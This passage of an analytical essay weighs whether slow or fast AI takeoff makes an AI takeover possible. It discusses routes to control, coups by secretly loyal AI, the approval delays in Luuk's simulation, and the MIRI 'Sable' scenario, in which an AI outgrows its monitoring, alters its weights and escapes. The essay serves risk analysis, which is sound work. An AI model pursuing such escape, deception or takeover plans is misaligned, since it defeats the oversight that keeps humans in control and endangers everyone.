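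During takeoff, a company in that position would also be short of AI researchers. If λ is 0.6, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good software would progress about a quarter as fast. It would need about a year to do what the leader did in three months, unless it could copy some of the leader's work.

### How rivals catch up

Followers can copy a leader in several ways. One is *distillation*, which means asking a stronger model a large number of questions and training another model on its answers. The follower needs access only to the product, not to the stronger model's code. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, into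 smaller models.

Distilled models are worse than the original, and the smallest are much worse. On a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent, the largest distilled model scored 62 per cent and the smallest scored 34 per cent. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company get close to the best general ability with several times less compute. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would probably still be unable to keep up completely, and distillation would give it no new ideas for overtaking the leader.

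Research ideas also spread when staff talk or change employers, and when outsiders work out how a product was made. Knowing that something is possible can persuade a rival to put serious effort into it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But the spread of ideas also helps the leaders, who can read what smaller companies publish and hire their researchers, usually by offering higher pay.

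A follower that learns a new method immediately may still need three months to train a model with it. Kokotajlo's correction leaves out this delay, because it assumes that rivals can use public ideas as soon as they appear. If copying always takes at least three months, a follower that relies on it will stay at least three months behind, however fast public research becomes. When progress is 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-month lead equals 25 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace.

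Theft can remove even that delay. A thief who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, gets the finished system without training anything. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) refer to a five-level security scale, the highest level of which would protect a company against the best-funded government hackers. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and doubt that any quick fix could get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

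Bostrom doubted that seeing a rival's work would be enough to catch up. On Grace's discussion page, one reader took him to mean that a project with access to the leader's code might still need months to change its approach, and asked why it couldn't just run the code. Another replied that the project might take a while to accept that its own technology would lose, and that the code might depend on the leader's hardware. A project that stole a model would also need enough chips to run many copies of it.

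Large and small projects are vulnerable in different ways. A company with millions of users gives its rivals many chances to distil its models, and any of its thousands of employees might leave with something valuable. A nine-person project with no product has little to fear from distillation and few people who could leak its work. But if a government found out what the project had, the team would be very unlikely to keep that government's hackers out.

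### What secrecy and hardware can protect

A developer can prevent distillation by not releasing its best model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached today's scores earlier with models they kept private, so the leaders' true lead may be longer than outsiders can measure. A private model can still speed up the company's own research, and Epoch AI thinks this could widen the leaders' advantage in capability over the next few years even if the gap in compute stays the same.

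One recent case gives some idea of how long secrecy can preserve a lead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted organisations so that they could repair their software first. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model had similarly strong abilities. Its developer had far less compute than Anthropic, a company with thousands of staff. A five-month lead would be short in a takeoff that lasted five years, but it would outlast a takeoff of a few weeks.

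A company that keeps its best model secret also gives up money that it could have spent on chips, while rivals that sell theirs can expand. A rich parent company or a government could cover the cost for some years. Nine people with no investors would probably have to sell something much sooner, unless their method was as cheap to run as Byrnes expects.

A lead in hardware is harder to copy than a lead in software, and may grow even when ideas spread freely. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they own. If the leader earns more from AI, it can buy more hardware, use more AI and earn more again. Its lead grows if effects like this are stronger than the spread of technology to the follower, and fades if they are weaker.

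Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. According to his summary of the results, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, with the gap still growing, in 40 to 60 per cent of the runs. In 96 per cent of those cases there was an intelligence explosion, in which better AI sped up AI progress. In 82 runs the leader reached that lead without one, almost always by reinvesting its income in hardware. The median time to reach it was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and fourteen and a half without.

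The percentages describe the range of assumptions Sytsma tried, so they are not probabilities. The model also compares whole economies, measures income instead of military power, and assumes people keep control of their AI. Still, it gives a reason to think a large resource base can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The process is slow enough for rivals to respond. When the follower slowed the leader's AI research and hardware purchases after the income gap had reached five to one, it avoided the 100-fold gap in more than 90 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with one.

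### When one step ahead is not enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead would be worth much even if a project could keep it. They argue against the view that a country should race to build human-level AI before its rivals because the winner would dominate the losers. Its supporters seem to imagine that AI will reach some level at which its owner can dominate anyone whose AI is even one level lower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it equally possible that no single step is decisive. An AI at level 30 might give its owner control over a rival at level 15, but not over a rival at level 29.

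If so, the lead a project needs depends heavily on generation time. If each level took three months, a project would need a lead of almost four years to be 15 levels ahead, and a rival three months behind would be only one level lower. If each level took a week, a 15-week lead would be enough, which is not much longer than the 93 days that Raschka measured. Nobody knows how many levels a decisive lead would require or how large each would be, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the size of the achievable lead as an open question.

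They also consider the objection that an intelligence explosion could produce a large lead very quickly. They reply that a country gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it weakens the argument about AI takeover much less, because an AI that had escaped its makers' control could use the lead itself.

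## What an AI needs besides a technical lead in order to take over

An AI far ahead of every rival still starts out as a program on somebody's computers, so to take over it has to turn its lead into control of armies, power stations, factories and governments. Christiano treated this mainly as a question of output when he compared a project's production with the world's militaries. But small groups have sometimes taken over countries far richer than themselves, so premise 4 may not require an AI to out-produce everyone else.

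### Three routes to control

An AI might invent technology so powerful that nobody could resist it. Yudkowsky's usual example is advanced nanotechnology. An AI that could design this might need very little to start, perhaps some money and a few people willing to help. But it would have to solve engineering problems far beyond present science.

An AI might instead take control of existing institutions by deceiving or persuading the people who run them, or by breaking into their computers. This requires no new science, but the AI would have to be better at politics or computer security than the people defending those institutions, and it would need a way to reach them.

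Alternatively, people might already have put the AI in charge of the resources it needs. An AI that runs a company's data centres, orders its supplies and writes its security software has much less left to take. It may need little more than human ability to take over, as long as people cannot or do not take back control.

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | What it must have at the start |
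|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming new technology | Invent and build things far beyond human science | Very little |
| Control of existing institutions | Out-plan and out-persuade skilled people | Access to people or systems with power |
| Resources people have handed over | Use what it has and keep people from taking it back | Control of machines, money or weapons |

This is why the nine people's AI would need a larger technical lead than the company's. If advanced AI takes huge data centres and paying customers to build, a takeover by an AI built in a basement is less likely, but the first AI able to attempt a takeover will probably start with more resources.

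People might give an AI a great deal of power. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala, lists reasons why an AI's makers might let it act freely or even put it in charge of a large corporation. Competitors may be doing the same, or the makers may feel sure the AI is safe or believe that confining it is wrong. Someone close to death might take the risk in desperation, and criminals might do it on purpose. An AI can also have control without formal authority. Sotala imagines one that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

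In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala argues that an AI could gain power in several ways, so blocking one of them is not enough. He is responding to the common objection that arguments for AI takeover require every event in a long chain to happen. His reply fairly answers anyone who rejects premise 4 because nanotechnology sounds far-fetched. It helps less with premise 5, because all three routes require the AI to have harmful aims.

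### A decisive advantage without a hard takeoff

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Kaj Sotala argued that an AI needs only enough skill in some form of attack to overcome the defences against that attack. It might be dangerous with a modest advantage in biological or cyber warfare and ordinary ability elsewhere. He therefore thought people usually debate the wrong question, which is whether an AI could quickly become superhuman at everything. They focus on this because such an AI could obviously defeat any defence. If Sotala is right, it matters much less how far recursive self-improvement can go before returns diminish.

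Sotala suspected that attackers often have an easier job than defenders. He cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Attackers also tend to adopt new technology sooner, since laws and bureaucracy do not slow them down. But Schneier adds that society has mostly won so far, because attackers could not do enough damage to destroy it. The history of crime and terrorism therefore supports Sotala's view only weakly, unless AI greatly increases the damage that one attacker can do.

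How much skill the AI needs also depends on what it wants. Sotala imagines an AI that cares only about calculating the digits of pi and could accept the destruction of civilisation if that removed a threat to its calculations. An AI that wanted to make living people happy would have to take over without killing many of them, which is harder. So the AIs that care least about people may need the least skill before they can act.

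Sotala says an AI that can destroy its opponents would also need the ability to rebuild. An AI that runs on electricity from human power stations would gain nothing by killing the people who operate them, unless it could run or replace the stations itself. A commenter added that as infrastructure becomes more automated, an AI will be able to survive without people more easily and will have more systems to attack.

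This condition favours a takeover late in a long takeoff. The AI built by nine people might emerge when there were few capable robots, and it would then have to keep most of humanity working until it had built some. The large company would have spent five years selling AI to manufacturers and power companies, so its AI might find much of that work already done.

An AI might still attack before it was ready. Sotala notes that if it expected people to destroy it soon, even a poor chance of rebuilding could be better than none. The same reasoning applies when several AIs are competing. Each might win if it prepared long enough, but the longer it waits, the more likely another is to act first. An AI whose lead is shrinking has a similar reason to hurry.

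Such an AI could cause enormous harm without taking over. Sotala's 2018 post introduces the term *major strategic advantage* for technological and other advantages large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society (serious worldwide harm, with at least ten million deaths). This is a much lower standard than a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

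In one of Sotala's scenarios, many developers build AIs that are not very capable. Several of these AIs attack anyway because they expect a stronger one to appear, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Humans remain in control, so premise 4 is false of all these AIs, but the disruption might weaken governments enough for a later AI to take over. People deciding whether to build a system would want to know about the risk of catastrophic damage as well as the risk of takeover.

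### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from history that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, with more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time, lost the city in a revolt, and captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and also seized its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had captured a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

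Kokotajlo thought that better weapons explained only part of the Spanish and Portuguese success. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. The Spanish and Portuguese also had experience of such campaigns, which helped them judge when to fight, whom to befriend and which promises they could break. An AI with a similar advantage in planning and diplomacy might not need any new physical technology. Kokotajlo imagined a war between two groups of humans in which the group with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are really in charge.

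Historians put more weight on local people and disease. Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists divisions inside both empires alongside Spanish boldness, guns and horses. Kokotajlo's own figures show how much the divisions mattered. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards were at most about 1 per cent of their own army, and they won by persuading one large part of the population to help them defeat another.

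This makes the analogy better evidence that an AI could take over institutions than that it could defeat the world with superior weapons. The East India Company's later conquest of Bengal followed the same pattern. In 1757 the company's forces under Robert Clive defeated Bengal's ruler at Plassey after Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, secretly agreed to change sides. Eight years later the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

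Disease is a more serious objection. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, killed its emperor and helped start a civil war. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox contributed as much to the fall of Tenochtitlán as military resources and strategy did. When the researcher Matthew Barnett and others raised this point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests.

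His main replies were that plague played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés, by his estimate, landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlán had. Even if disease had made the Aztecs 90 per cent weaker, they would still have been a hundred times stronger on paper. Barnett answered that a society that loses most of its people may lose a far larger share of its power, because nobody is left to give orders or harvest food. Barnett also pointed out that Afonso mostly took ports, not whole civilisations.

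Both of Barnett's points seem right, and they weaken the claim that slightly better weapons and planning are enough. But they do not show that a conqueror has to be stronger than everyone else combined. Disease and civil war made the Aztecs and Incas less able to resist, but did not give the Spaniards many more soldiers. Similarly, an AI could benefit from a war, a pandemic or a political crisis that it did nothing to cause.

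The conquerors had some advantages that the nine-person project's AI would lack. Kokotajlo admits that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences because they claimed to represent a great power. They could also live on local food, whereas an AI needs chips and electricity. The conquests were also slow by the standards of a takeoff. Cortés needed two years to capture one city, and the Spanish did not completely control the Inca empire until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

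### When a few people could seize power with AI

Conquerors and dictators have always needed many soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, which is one reason coups often fail. In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group...* (2025), Davidson warns that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing their work instead.

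He describes three threats. In a military coup, a small group uses AI to turn existing forces against the government. A private group might instead build its own army of AI-controlled weapons. Or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on the leader's power. Building an army from nothing requires the most new technology, while an elected leader may need the least because they start with a government.

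Developers could also train an AI to be secretly loyal to one person. From outside, such an AI would look much like one that had secretly developed harmful aims on its own. Both would behave well until they had enough control, and both could use the same drones, office software or security systems.

However, a human leader has legal authority to give some of the orders, and many people will obey a president or a chief executive without asking for reasons. An AI acting for itself would have to win over such a person or forge the orders. It could also help an ambitious leader seize power and then stop obeying that leader. Davidson's cases are therefore relevant even to someone who thinks that no AI could organise a coup by itself, because the human could do the politically difficult part first.

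A government that wanted to prevent both kinds of takeover could keep people in roles where their refusal to cooperate would matter. The nine people have no such roles to automate, but a large company that supplies AI to an army or a civil service may be replacing the people whose cooperation a plotter would need.

### Whether intelligence can speed up experiments

Whether an AI could take over by developing new technology depends on how quickly it could learn what works in the physical world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to argue that greater intelligence helps less than people expect.

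In the simulation, an agent has a list of ideas and tests them one at a time. Some improve its technology, and others do nothing or would make it worse. Some ideas become available only after earlier ones succeed. Luuk represents intelligence as β (beta), the chance that the agent picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random. An ordinary agent has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. Each test takes the same amount of time for both.

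If a fraction *r* of the available ideas would work, the chance that the next test succeeds is:

β + (1 − β) × *r*

Being good at choosing ideas is more valuable when fewer of them would work. If half would work, the superintelligent agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the ordinary agent 55 per cent, so the superintelligent agent is only about 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred would work, they succeed about 90 and 11 per cent of the time, and the superintelligent agent is more than eight times as fast.

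The table gives the average time each agent took to make every improvement it could find. In the runs with approval delays, ten important steps took 20 times as long as usual in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical case.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no extra useless ideas | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge available, many useless ideas | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
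| Digital research from little knowledge | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical research, with tests 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| The same with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeover. Intelligence makes little difference on easy tasks, and although it makes a large difference on hard ones, the tests that hard tasks require in the physical world still take a long time.

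The 1.8-fold result is small because even the ordinary agent finishes the task quickly. If an AI were that close to a dangerous technology, people would have little time to respond, even if the AI had only a small advantage over a human researcher.

The upper limit on the speed-up is the ratio of the two β values Luuk chose, 0.9 for the superintelligent agent and 0.1 for the ordinary one, which gives nine. Neither value is based on experiments with real scientists. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with one whose β was 0.009, the limit rose to 100 and the speed-up in physical research was 55. Since β cannot be more than 1, no mind in the model could be more than ten times as fast as the ordinary agent.

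Other assumptions remove most of the ways a superintelligence might do better. Thinking takes no time in the simulation, so an AI gains nothing by thinking a thousand times faster than a person. Both agents choose ideas from the same list, so the AI can never have one that the ordinary agent would not eventually test. It also cannot invent a quicker test. Luuk admits that the fixed testing time is his strongest assumption and that better instruments could make later tests much faster, though someone would first have to build and check them.

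The remaining point, that some tests have to happen in order, is sensible. In the physical scenario, each test takes 100 units of time, and the superintelligent agent needs about ten tests while the ordinary agent needs about 88. The superintelligent agent would finish in about ten weeks if each test took a week, but would need about a decade if each took a year. The simulation doesn't show which is more realistic, so Luuk relies on examples, such as drug trials that take years and the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012.

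Luuk accepts that an AI could learn much faster when it can run all its tests on a computer. He recommends requiring independent approvals and physical keys for important digital actions, so that a person must act before the AI can continue. No agent in the simulation can get around the delay this causes, so the results do not show how well approvals would work against an AI that could deceive the approver. Luuk also warns that companies have commercial reasons to remove approvals that slow them down.

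### How fast factories could grow

Forethought, by contrast, does not expect slow experiments to prevent rapid progress. In its paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, it estimates that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, or 10,000-fold after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

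Part of its reasoning is that researchers with plenty of time to think could design much better experiments, learn more from old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. Fields such as mathematics and computer science could also advance quickly while particle physics was held up by the need for machines. That would raise the average rate of progress, but an AI planning a takeover needs particular technologies, and one slow step could delay the whole plan, although the AI could look for a plan that avoided slow steps.

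One of Forethought's calculations treats research as 70 per cent thinking and 30 per cent physical work and equipment. To make progress ten times as fast with the same laboratories, the world would need about 80 times as much thinking, compared with 22 times if equipment did not matter. The figure of 80 assumes that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs is exactly 1. If thinking replaced laboratory equipment only as well as workers replace machinery in American factories, even unlimited thinking would not make progress ten times as fast.

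New laboratories could remove that limit, but someone has to build them. Forethought expects an "industrial explosion" once AI and robots can do nearly all skilled work, because factories could then make more factories and robots without waiting for human workers. In one example, an automated factory takes two years to build a copy of itself and three-quarters of the factories are doing so at any time, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

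Robots might multiply faster. Forethought considers a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. Because it can work about five times as many hours, it does $250,000 worth of work a year. It might cost $25,000 a year to run, so it would pay for itself in under six months. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week, which Forethought takes as a sign that very advanced machines might one day grow faster still.

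The early stages would be slower, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the world was making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Reaching a billion a year would take nearly 17 doublings, or about eight years if production doubled every six months and about 41 if it doubled every two and a half years. Outside investment could speed up the beginning, but the process would still look more like a company's five-year takeoff than the nine people's one-week takeoff.

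An industrial explosion would give governments more warning than a software breakthrough, because nobody could hide that many factories. But people would also be building the robots and power stations an AI would need to survive without humans, probably gladly, because the profits would be so large. In Sotala's terms, this would remove the AI's need to rebuild.

Until then, supply chains limit what an AI could do with a sudden success. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. One reader objected that German tanks would soon have stopped, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel or suitable steel. Kokotajlo first thought that the Germans could capture and reorganise what they needed, but then accepted that the reader might be right. An AI would likewise depend on electricity, spare parts and replacement chips from companies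 in many countries.

### Nuclear weapons

Military power also limits what a technical lead can achieve. A country with a *second-strike capability* can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own, so even an enemy with a much stronger economy and better technology cannot safely attack it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed whether AI could change this. An attacker would have to destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

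AI could help with all three, for example by combining data from many sensors to search for submarines. But the attacker would have to be almost certain of success, since one surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

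Nobody could test such an attack on the real target beforehand. Defenders can also cheaply make its success less certain, with measures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster missile launchers. Winter-Levy expects some of these limits to hold even in a very fast takeoff, because the laws of physics would not change and armed forces take time to adopt new technology. He thinks the danger is greatest when AI improves faster than other countries can adapt. Those countries would notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean, but might not notice that a rival had become much better at analysing data it already collected.

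He also doubts that technical superiority brings political control. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and the Taliban in Afghanistan, but lost both wars.

Nuclear deterrence is a strong argument against one government using AI to dominate all the others, but it applies less well to an AI acting for itself. Presidents hesitate to launch a nuclear attack partly because of voters, allies and moral rules, which need not restrain an AI. An AI also has no cities to protect, and other countries may not know where to aim. But a nuclear war would still destroy chips and power stations, so deterrence should have some effect on any AI that depends on them.

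Deterrence could also protect an AI that gained control of a nuclear-armed government, without the AI needing to attack anybody. Other countries might still be able to stop it from ruling the world, but they could not safely remove it by force. An AI that a large company had already installed across that government's offices and armed forces would be much closer to gaining this control than one in a nine-person project.

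## Whether slow progress gives more than one chance to correct a misaligned AI

Premise 6 is that nobody finds and fixes the fault in the AI's aims in time. The nine people have about a week to find it, while the company has five years, enough for twenty versions if it releases one every three months. The company might learn from its mistakes with the weaker versions before it builds one that could take over. Or it might spend those years learning to control AIs that could never have escaped, and then discover that its methods fail on one that can.

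Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, however careful its makers were, because "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Reviewers soon debated whether this claim is true only if takeoff is fast.

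### What Collier and Harms disagree about

Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, argued that the book's case depends on fast takeoff, which gets two sentences in its introduction. She wrote that AI had improved quickly but along fairly predictable curves. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, yet it had already spent years in that range. She thought people would have "more than one shot at the goal" if progress stays continuous, even if it is fairly fast. In her view, the book's certainty makes sense only if the first dangerous AI is so unlike earlier ones that researchers can learn nothing from studying them.

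Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, disagreed. Harms works at MIRI and thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but he said the book had shown him that the main argument works without one. He accepted that slow progress is safer and that experience with weaker AIs would help, but he didn't see why it would give people a second chance. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. He compared the situation to an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Engineers would have learned a lot from earlier space missions about how to deflect it, but they would still get only one attempt.

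Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in the book's online supplement. According to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, and how fast this happens makes little difference. They think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but use it mainly as a reason to act soon. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, they write that a gradual transition "would very likely be catastrophic". Harms therefore describes their position correctly, though whether their argument supports it is a separate question.

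In the comments on Harms's essay, Collier narrowed her claim. She admitted that she had used terms such as "intelligence explosion", "fast takeoff" and "discontinuity" carelessly, but she still held that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. She thought gradual progress gave people good reason to hope they might be safe, though no guarantee, whereas the book sets out to show that they will definitely die. She would have agreed with a book that called the risk unacceptably high.

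### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book tells a story about Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. Sable has long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. It does most of its reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words, so Galvanic relies on other AIs to translate some of that reasoning, imperfectly, into English.

In the scenario, Galvanic's engineers set Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. While thinking, it develops more effective ways of thinking, and the monitoring tools that worked on its earlier thoughts no longer detect the dangerous ones. It realises that it can change its own weights to gain skills, and finds a plan for escaping the data centre. Over the following months it develops a virus that causes cancer and uses the emergency to gain control. Sable also builds the tiny molecular machines that Yudkowsky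 has often written about, but only after humans have lost control.

According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares made Sable unable to improve itself very much until then so that the story would not depend on an intelligence explosion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), therefore thought that Collier was arguing against a claim they had not made. Sable does depend on a large resource base, though. In our example, only the company, not the nine people, could have built an AI that gets its advantage from running on a huge number of machines.

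Collier accepted that Sable does not go through a classic intelligence explosion, but still thought it changes far too suddenly. Sable seems to gain both the desire and the ability to escape overnight, when, in the book's words, "a new sort of mind begins to think". Another commenter objected that the book describes AIs in 2024 that had already thought about how to avoid retraining, so Sable is just the first one clever enough to come up with a plan that works. The commenter added that several improvements often arrive in one training run, as when OpenAI's models gained tools, training in step-by-step reasoning and AI-generated data at about the same time, but still expected real progress to be somewhat smoother than in the story.

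A third participant offered a better defence of the book. Sable's new way of thinking both makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring, but an update could defeat the monitoring without making an AI more capable. For example, if an earnest AI with a humourless supervisor learns to be sarcastic, it may be no more capable than before, but the supervisor will misunderstand what it says. Supervision can therefore fail suddenly, with no warning in the test scores, even while ability rises smoothly.

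Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the Sable story partly because it was easy to write. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they outline another story without a breakthrough. AI spreads slowly through the economy and often does things nobody quite intended, and people find workarounds that mostly succeed. Then, "on some Tuesday that starts out like any other", AIs acting together become able to push humans aside. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, explains that a retelling of the Sable story left out the long-term memory and the parallel scaling because stronger versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. So we can't tell from Sable's sudden night whether the argument needs a sudden jump.

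### The critical try

*A Closer Look at Before and After* gives the supplement's fullest statement of the argument. "Before" is the period when no AI could kill everyone or resist correction, and "After" begins when one AI or a group of AIs could. The argument has three premises.

1. Some AI or group of AIs will be the first that could take control if its aims were wrong.
2. If its aims are wrong, nobody will be able to undo the failure.
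3. Everything its makers know about giving AIs the right aims will have come from AIs that could not take control.

It follows that their methods have to work the first time they face the conditions that matter.

The first premise does not require a jump in ability, since ability that grows steadily can still cross a threshold at a particular time. Collier disputes the idea that some level of intelligence is enough for world domination. She points out that taking over depends on the opponents as well as on the AI, and she suspects that much of it is not limited by intelligence. The biologists she consulted were very sceptical that an AI could design the kind of biological weapon MIRI imagines without many slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs are better than human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone.

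People can strengthen their defences against a misaligned AI by securing laboratories and computers and by using earlier AIs to help. They can also weaken those defences by putting AIs in charge of factories and weapons. Collier's point means that the date of the critical try depends on what people do, but there will still be one unless defences stay ahead of AI indefinitely.

The chance that an AI could take over may also rise gradually, with no precise moment at which it becomes able to win. Suppose that five successive AIs would have a 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 per cent chance of taking over if they tried. If all of them had harmful aims and tried immediately, the first would almost certainly fail, and everyone would learn about the problem. If each waited for a 90 per cent chance, the first three would behave well and the fourth would probably win. Smooth progress therefore gives useful warning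 only if some AIs try when they are likely to fail, or if researchers can detect harmful aims in an AI that is still behaving well.

Sotala suggested that an AI might have reason to attempt a takeover at bad odds if it expected a stronger rival to replace it. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepted that an AI with a 10 per cent chance of success might do this and so give people a warning. But the participant argued that an AI that could be 95 per cent confident of success would still be in a significantly new situation, which the earlier attempt would not have tested.

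The second premise is nearly true by definition, since an AI that people could still overpower would not yet have taken control. The main objection is that other AIs would step in. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a plan for several superintelligences to police one another would also have to work on its first real test. They write in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI* that it makes little difference whether one AI or a group carries out the plan. Their version of premise 6 therefore does not require premise 3 of the larger argument, that one project does most of the improving.

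The supplement uses an analogy to explain why success with weaker AIs may not be enough. People who are thinking of making a colleague called Bob dictator of their country could first make him mock dictator of a town and see how he behaves. But the townspeople could still beat Bob up or refuse him the job, so the trial would show little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, developers could trick an AI into believing it had a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that builds a real escape route and understands it.

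A lot of evidence doesn't guarantee success under new conditions either. Newton's physics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but engineers who used it to send a spacecraft between the stars at close to the speed of light would miss their target. The only advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator who blocked the launch because of that drift would have seemed absurd.

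These premises show that there will be a step nobody has fully tested, however slowly AI improves, but not how large that step will be or that developers will fail to make it. According to the supplement itself, engineers who understand a problem well enough sometimes get things right the first time, including with space probes that nobody could repair after launch. The conclusion that failure is nearly certain also requires the premise that people will still understand AI too poorly when the critical try arrives. That premise is a forecast about safety research, which is much harder to make if the critical try is many years and many AI systems away.

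### Many releases instead of one

Some people reject the first premise. They expect control to pass to AIs gradually over many releases, with no single system taking over. If so, developers can release an imperfect AI, see what goes wrong and correct it in the next version, as engineers do with almost everything else.

Their favourite example is Sydney, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself in early 2023. It told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The fault was embarrassing, but nobody had to get Sydney right the first time. By the time Collier wrote her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and she wrote that such openly hostile behaviour was extremely rare.

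*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* compares advanced AIs to genetically engineered humans. If the technology kept improving, each generation of enhanced people would be smarter and healthier than the last, and eventually they would hold most of the important jobs and much of the wealth. Together they might be able to seize power by force. But there would be no single day when someone created "the superhuman", and Barnett expects that enhanced people would mostly work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing them.

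The comparison with enhanced humans makes a gradual transfer of power easy to imagine. It is less useful for judging whether the transfer would go well, because we already expect enhanced humans to have roughly human aims, since they would grow up in families and have unenhanced friends and relatives. If each generation cared slightly less about ordinary people than the last, a slow transition could end as badly as a coup, and the point of no return might pass without any event that people would recognise as a takeover. This could happen even if no single AI were in charge.

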